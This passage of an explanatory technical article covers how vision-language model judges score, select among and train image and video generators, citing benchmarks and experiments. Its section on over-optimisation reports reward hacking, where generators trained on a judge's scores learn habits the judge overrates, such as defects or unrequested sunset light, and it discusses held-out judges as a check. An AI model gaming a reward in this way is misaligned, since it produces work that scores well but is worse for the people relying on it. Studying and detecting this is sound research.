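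An average can hide a split in the distribution. A video with a probability of 0.5 for "bad" and 0.5 for "excellent" scores 0.50, the same as a video given "fair" with a probability of 1. Li and colleagues therefore also calculate a confidence from the entropy of the distribution, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. On their scale from 0 to 1, the "fair" video has a confidence of 1 and the split video has 0.57.

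The best evidence that the average beats the written rating comes from judgments of text. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases across the models, benchmarks and instructions that Wang, Zhang and Choi tested. When GPT-4o's most probable ratings for two answers tied on the 9-point scale, the average was still higher for the better answer 72% of the time.

A scale with several levels should work better than a yes/no question when the size of the fault matters. A yes-probability expresses how sure the model is that the image matches the prompt, not how closely it matches. Suppose the prompt asks for four white bicycles, and one image shows five while another shows a teapot. A good judge may be nearly certain that the answer is "No" for both, so both score about 0.01, but on a scale from 1 to 5 the first might average 3.8 and the second 1.0. A scale should also work better for qualities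 that have no natural pass mark, such as how good a video looks. If each requirement is either met or not, a yes/no question is simpler and less open to interpretation. This reasoning is based on what the two methods measure, and there seem to be few, if any, direct tests of them on the same model and images.

### Choosing between two outputs

When two outputs are both good, their separate scores may be too close to show which is better. A judge that receives both can compare the details directly, but whether this helps depends on the model. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, GPT-4o reached 90.5% when it chose between two answers and 88.0% when it rated them separately. The smaller models often did better with separate ratings. Separate scoring also mainly helped small models in the *UVE* tests of video.

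Small models also needed to reason before choosing. When Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging, didn't write an explanation first, its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below chance. So direct comparison is one case where the benefit of reasoning can outweigh the loss of a graded score.

A pairwise choice has probabilities too, and they help with order bias. Suppose the judge gives image A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The two written choices contradict each other, which leaves a tie, but the average probability of 0.65 favours A. Using probabilities this way raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68.9% to 74.2% on one of the text benchmarks when it wrote an explanation first. GPT-4o, which gave no explanation, improved only from 89.7% to 90.5%.

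The main drawback of comparing images in pairs is the number of comparisons. Ten images need ten separate scores, but they form 45 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders takes 90 runs.

### Evaluators trained on human ratings

Fine-tuning on human ratings can teach a model how much raters care about different faults, which asking a better question or reading the answer differently cannot do. The fine-tuned model may write its rating, as *GRADEO* does for video, or give a number directly.

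Training can make up for an old backbone, but the benefit may not carry over to other sets of ratings. Han and colleagues trained FGA-BLIP2, which uses a backbone from 2023, on human annotations. In the comparison by Ramos and colleagues, its Spearman correlation on TIFA160 was 0.760, slightly higher than that of VQAScore on Qwen3.5-27B, but it was more than 0.13 behind on GenAI-Bench (0.564) and RichHF-18K (0.512). Size doesn't guarantee good results either. UniGenBench++, a fine-tuned evaluator with 72 billion parameters, reached only 0.461 on GenAI-Bench, well below VQAScore with a 4-billion-parameter model that wasn't fine-tuned for the task.

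Fine-tuning is most promising when there are many ratings, a fixed rating guideline and a steady supply of similar outputs. It can also help with properties that ordinary models judge poorly, such as physical plausibility in video. If ratings are scarce, an alternative is the method in *DPC-VQA*, which leaves the multimodal model unchanged and trains only a limited correction to its score. This takes less than 2% of the trainable parameters that fine-tuning usually involves.

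When a better backbone model comes out, the owners of a fine-tuned evaluator also have to train again to use it, whereas VQAScore users need only swap in the new model and check its scores against some human ratings.

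## What happens when the score is used to select or train?

A score can also improve what a generator produces, either by choosing among its outputs or by changing the generator itself. Su and colleagues describe both uses. The simpler one is best-of-N selection, which leaves the generator as it is:

1. Generate N outputs for the same prompt.
2. Have the judge score each one.
3. Keep the output with the highest score.

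Reinforcement learning uses the score as a reward and changes the generator's weights. A common version works on groups:

1. Generate a group of outputs for one prompt and score each.
2. Compare each score with the group's average.
3. Adjust the weights so that the above-average outputs become more likely and the others less likely.
4. Repeat with other prompts, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original generator.

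The comparison in the second step gives each output an advantage, which Yu and Lu (2026), in *CAST*, calculate as

advantage = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

### Four images that all get "Yes"

Suppose a generator draws four images for "the moon is over the cow", and the judge would answer "Yes" to all of them:

| Image | Yes-probability | Advantage from the written answer | Advantage from the probability |
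|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0 | 1.16 |
| B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.74 | 0 | −0.41 |
| D | 0.59 | 0 | −1.43 |

If each "Yes" counts as 1, every image's score equals the group's average, so all four advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from the group. Selection among the four is then random. If the probability of "Yes" is the score instead, A is selected, and training moves the generator towards A and B and away from C and D.

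Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate tiny differences between scores. If the four probabilities were 0.970, 0.968, 0.966 and 0.964, the advantages would be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, about as large as before, although the differences are probably noise. *UniWorld-V2* (2025), which trains image editors on a probability-weighted rating from 0 to 5, therefore skips groups with a high average and little variation, as does *CheckDistill* (2026).

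Hard verdicts can still give a training signal if the judge answers several questions about each image. *Lens* (2026) has GPT-4.1-mini return 1 or 0 for each criterion in a rubric, so images can differ in how many criteria they meet.

### Selection by VQAScore

Li and colleagues ran the best direct test of selection by yes-probability. For each of 800 GenAI-Bench prompts, they generated nine images with DALL-E 3 and nine with Stable Diffusion XL. Three people rated every image from 1 to 5. The table shows the average human rating of the selected images. PickScore is a version of CLIP trained on human preferences.

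| Selection | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Random image | 4.11 | 3.48 |
| Best of 3 by VQAScore | 4.23 | 3.62 |
| Best of 9 by VQAScore | 4.33 | 3.75 |
| Best of 9 by Davidsonian questions | 4.18 | 3.58 |
| Best of 9 by PickScore | 4.17 | 3.64 |
| Best of 9 by CLIPScore | 4.09 | 3.55 |
| Best of 9 by the human ratings | 4.68 | 4.12 |

With nine images to choose from, selecting by VQAScore gave about 40% of the improvement that selecting by human ratings gave. The true share is probably higher, because the same human ratings were used both to choose the images in the last row and to grade them, so ratings that were too high by chance inflated that row's improvement.

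For DALL-E 3, most of the gain came from prompts that require skills such as counting or comparison, where the average rating rose from 3.82 to 4.12. On basic prompts, the average rose only from 4.62 to 4.71 because there was little room for improvement.

### Correlation across prompts and within one

A judge can have a good correlation with human ratings and still be bad at selection. Here is an extreme example with two images for each of two prompts:

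| | Human rating | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, image 1 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Easy prompt, image 2 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Hard prompt, image 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Hard prompt, image 2 | 1 | 0.30 |

The Pearson correlation over all four images is 0.91 because the judge correctly gives higher scores to the images for the easy prompt. But for each prompt, it picks the worse image. Selection depends only on score differences between images for the same prompt, and so does training that compares outputs in a group.

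Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this problem with a text judge in March 2026. GPT-5 rated four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores for the answers. After subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation was only 0.27. Landesberg also calculated how much of the possible improvement the judge achieved:

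recovery = (quality of chosen answer − average quality) / (quality of best answer − average quality)

with each term averaged over all prompts. Recovery was 21.0%, and the judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Ties were part of the reason, since the judge used only about 20 different ratings and two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On pairs that had tied but differed in reference quality, it chose correctly 78.5% of the time, so it had often detected a difference that its ratings did not show. These figures are for choosing between two answers and include some very easy pairs. Landesberg found that direct comparison did not always help as much when choosing among four.

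For images, a Spearman correlation pooled over many prompts is therefore weak evidence that a judge can choose among images for one prompt. The selection test on GenAI-Bench is much better evidence. Anyone planning to select or train with a judge should have people rate several outputs per prompt and check how well the judge's scores correlate with those ratings within each prompt.

Selection is limited to the images the generator has drawn, however good the judge is. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) reports that selecting the best of 32 images with a vision-language model raised the geometric-mean score on GenEval 2 from 34.2% to 41.6%. The paper's own method checks each requirement separately, then edits the image or draws a new one, depending on what failed. It reached 71.5% with an average of 13.6 runs of the generator or editor. Editing probably accounts for much of the difference, so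 the comparison doesn't show how good the selection was, but it suggests that knowing which requirement failed is useful.

### Training on a probability

VQAScore itself has served as a reward. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) combines it with other rewards and converts the scores of two images, s and t, into an estimated chance that the first is better:

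chance that the first image wins = s^α / (s^α + t^α)

A larger α gives the same score difference more weight. With scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the chance is 0.60 when α is 1 and 0.69 when α is 2.

The largest reported gains from a yes-probability come from *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance project. The team trained judges with 1 to 26 billion parameters to compare two images for the same prompt. The generator first produces several candidates, and the judge picks the best as a reference. During training, the reward is the probability of "yes" when the judge answers whether a new image is better than the reference. The training method, ReFL, calculates how small changes to the image would change the reward and uses the result to update the generator. A written "yes" wouldn't work here because it doesn't change gradually with the image.

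People scored the images out of 100 by checking whether they showed the key elements of 240 prompts. Wu and colleagues also used a simpler version of the judge, which scores one image at a time, to keep the most promising candidates at several points during generation. The last column shows the result of using this selection without training the generator.

| Judge | FLUX.1-dev, trained | Seedream 3.0, trained | Seedream 3.0, selection |
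|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | 70.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| 26 billion parameters | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.5 |

The yes-probability accounts for little of the improvement. When an 8-billion-parameter judge gave a yes-probability instead of a number from an added output layer, the score rose from 70.8 to 71.6 for FLUX.1-dev and from 80.7 to 81.0 for Seedream 3.0. Comparing with a reference image added another 1.4 and 0.6 points. Both kinds of judge give graded scores, so this test doesn't show how a yes-probability compares with a written verdict as a reward.

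Training with the largest judge also helped ByteDance's video model, Seedance 1.0, match prompts. When people compared clips from before and after training, they rated the trained version better more often than worse, by 49 percentage points for video generated from text and 47 for video generated from an image.

Yu and Lu calculate a separate advantage for each Soft-TIFA question and apply it mainly to the part of the image that the question concerns, because a single reward doesn't show which part of the prompt the image got wrong. For FLUX.2-dev, training on a single combined score raised the GenEval 2 result from 83.16 to 84.54, while training with separate advantages raised it to 85.95. For Qwen-Image-2512, the result rose from 78.02 to 79.59 with the combined score and to 80.81 with separate advantages.

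Another kind of reward uses the probability of the prompt instead of the probability of "Yes". Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, show Qwen3-VL-32B an image, ask for a description, and calculate how likely the model would be to write the original prompt:

reward = average over the prompt's tokens of ln P(token | image, request, earlier tokens)

If an image leaves out something in the prompt, the model should assign a lower probability to the words for it. Liu and colleagues found that the prompt's probability worked better as a reward than ratings written by the same model.

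### Over-optimisation

A generator trained on a judge's scores learns to do whatever raises them, including things the judge rewards by mistake. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as rising scores for images that people consider worse. Li and colleagues report that VQAScore miscounts large numbers of objects, overlooks small details and misreads ambiguous phrases, and these weaknesses could lead to reward hacking. For example, a generator trained on VQAScore could get a high reward for drawing only roughly the right number of birds.

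An image can score high because it is good or because the judge overrated it, and picking the highest score favours both. If quality and error are independent and vary in the same way, on average only half of the winning image's lead in score reflects better quality. Training on the score can make this problem worse, because it can make images that the judge overrates much more common, while selection can only choose among images that the generator already produces.

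*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with different rewards and tracked other scores. The rewards included HPS, which predicts human preferences, and ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge prompt alignment by token probability. The reward used in training generally rose, while some other scores fell. VQAScore showed no consistent improvement under any reward, even ORM. Every reward also led to images with structural defects such as duplicated limbs. HPS encouraged oversaturated colours, and ORM encouraged simpler scenes centred on the requested objects.

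The harm is clearest for HPS. Training the 7-billion-parameter generator with it raised GPT-4o's average rating for beauty from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered the rating for realism from 0.55 to 0.47. Training with ORM, the token-probability judge, raised the realism rating slightly, from 0.55 to 0.58, and the rating for consistency with the prompt from 0.43 to 0.44. By GPT-4o's ratings, training with ORM did not make the images worse overall, though it did not prevent defects.

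Hong and colleagues also tested the rewards on 202 pairs, each with a clean and a defective image for the same prompt. Although ORM uses token probabilities, it gave both images the same score in 149 pairs, which may be correct if the question is only about prompt alignment. To address this, they used a second reward, the normalised probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic defects. This reward gave the clean image the higher score in 161 pairs. Adding it to ORM raised the 7-billion-parameter generator's realism rating from 0.58 to 0.64 and its consistency rating from 0.44 to 0.47.

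A generator can also learn habits that its score doesn't penalise. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a critic rewrote prompts after the generator made mistakes, and the generator learned from the rewritten versions. When the researchers told the critic to add sunset light, one training method raised Qwen-Image-2512's geometric-mean score on GenEval 2 from 31.8 to 37.6, but more than 80% of the trained model's images showed sunset light. The rewritten prompts caused this habit, not a yes-probability reward, but a reward made from questions about the prompt has the same weakness, because an image can satisfy every question and still contain a great deal that nobody asked for.

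### Checking with another judge and with people

The judge that provides the reward is a poor measure of the result. *RewardSDS* (2025), which uses several reward models to guide image generation, found that guidance from each model scored best when that model was also the evaluator. The paper also reports ratings of the images from 50 people. A held-out judge, which plays no part in selection or training, is less likely to give high scores to the same mistakes, especially if it comes from a different model family.

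Liu and colleagues trained image generators with a Qwen judge, then used Gemini 3 Flash to compare images from before and after training. For Z-Image, Gemini chose the trained version in 61.5% of comparisons and the original in 34.7%. For Qwen-Image-2512, the figures were 53.3% and 37.0%. Yu and Lu measured their GenEval 2 gains with the same judge that supplied the rewards. They used new prompts, and overall quality rose slightly on a separate benchmark, but some of the gain in alignment could still come from the generator learning what that judge scores highly.

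Wu and colleagues check for reward hacking by measuring how much the rewards vary. They take nearly identical rewards late in training as a sign that the generator has settled on a narrow set of high-scoring outputs. The rewards varied more with larger judges. The test is indirect, because rewards could also converge when most outputs are good, or vary because the judge is noisy. The improvement in human ratings is stronger evidence that the larger judges were better to train on.

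A held-out judge can also miss a problem if it answers the same questions as the judge used in training. In the sunset experiment, the researchers had introduced the habit deliberately, so they could measure it by having a model from another family, InternVL3.5-38B, look specifically for sunset light. With an unplanned habit, someone has to look through the images first to find out what to ask.
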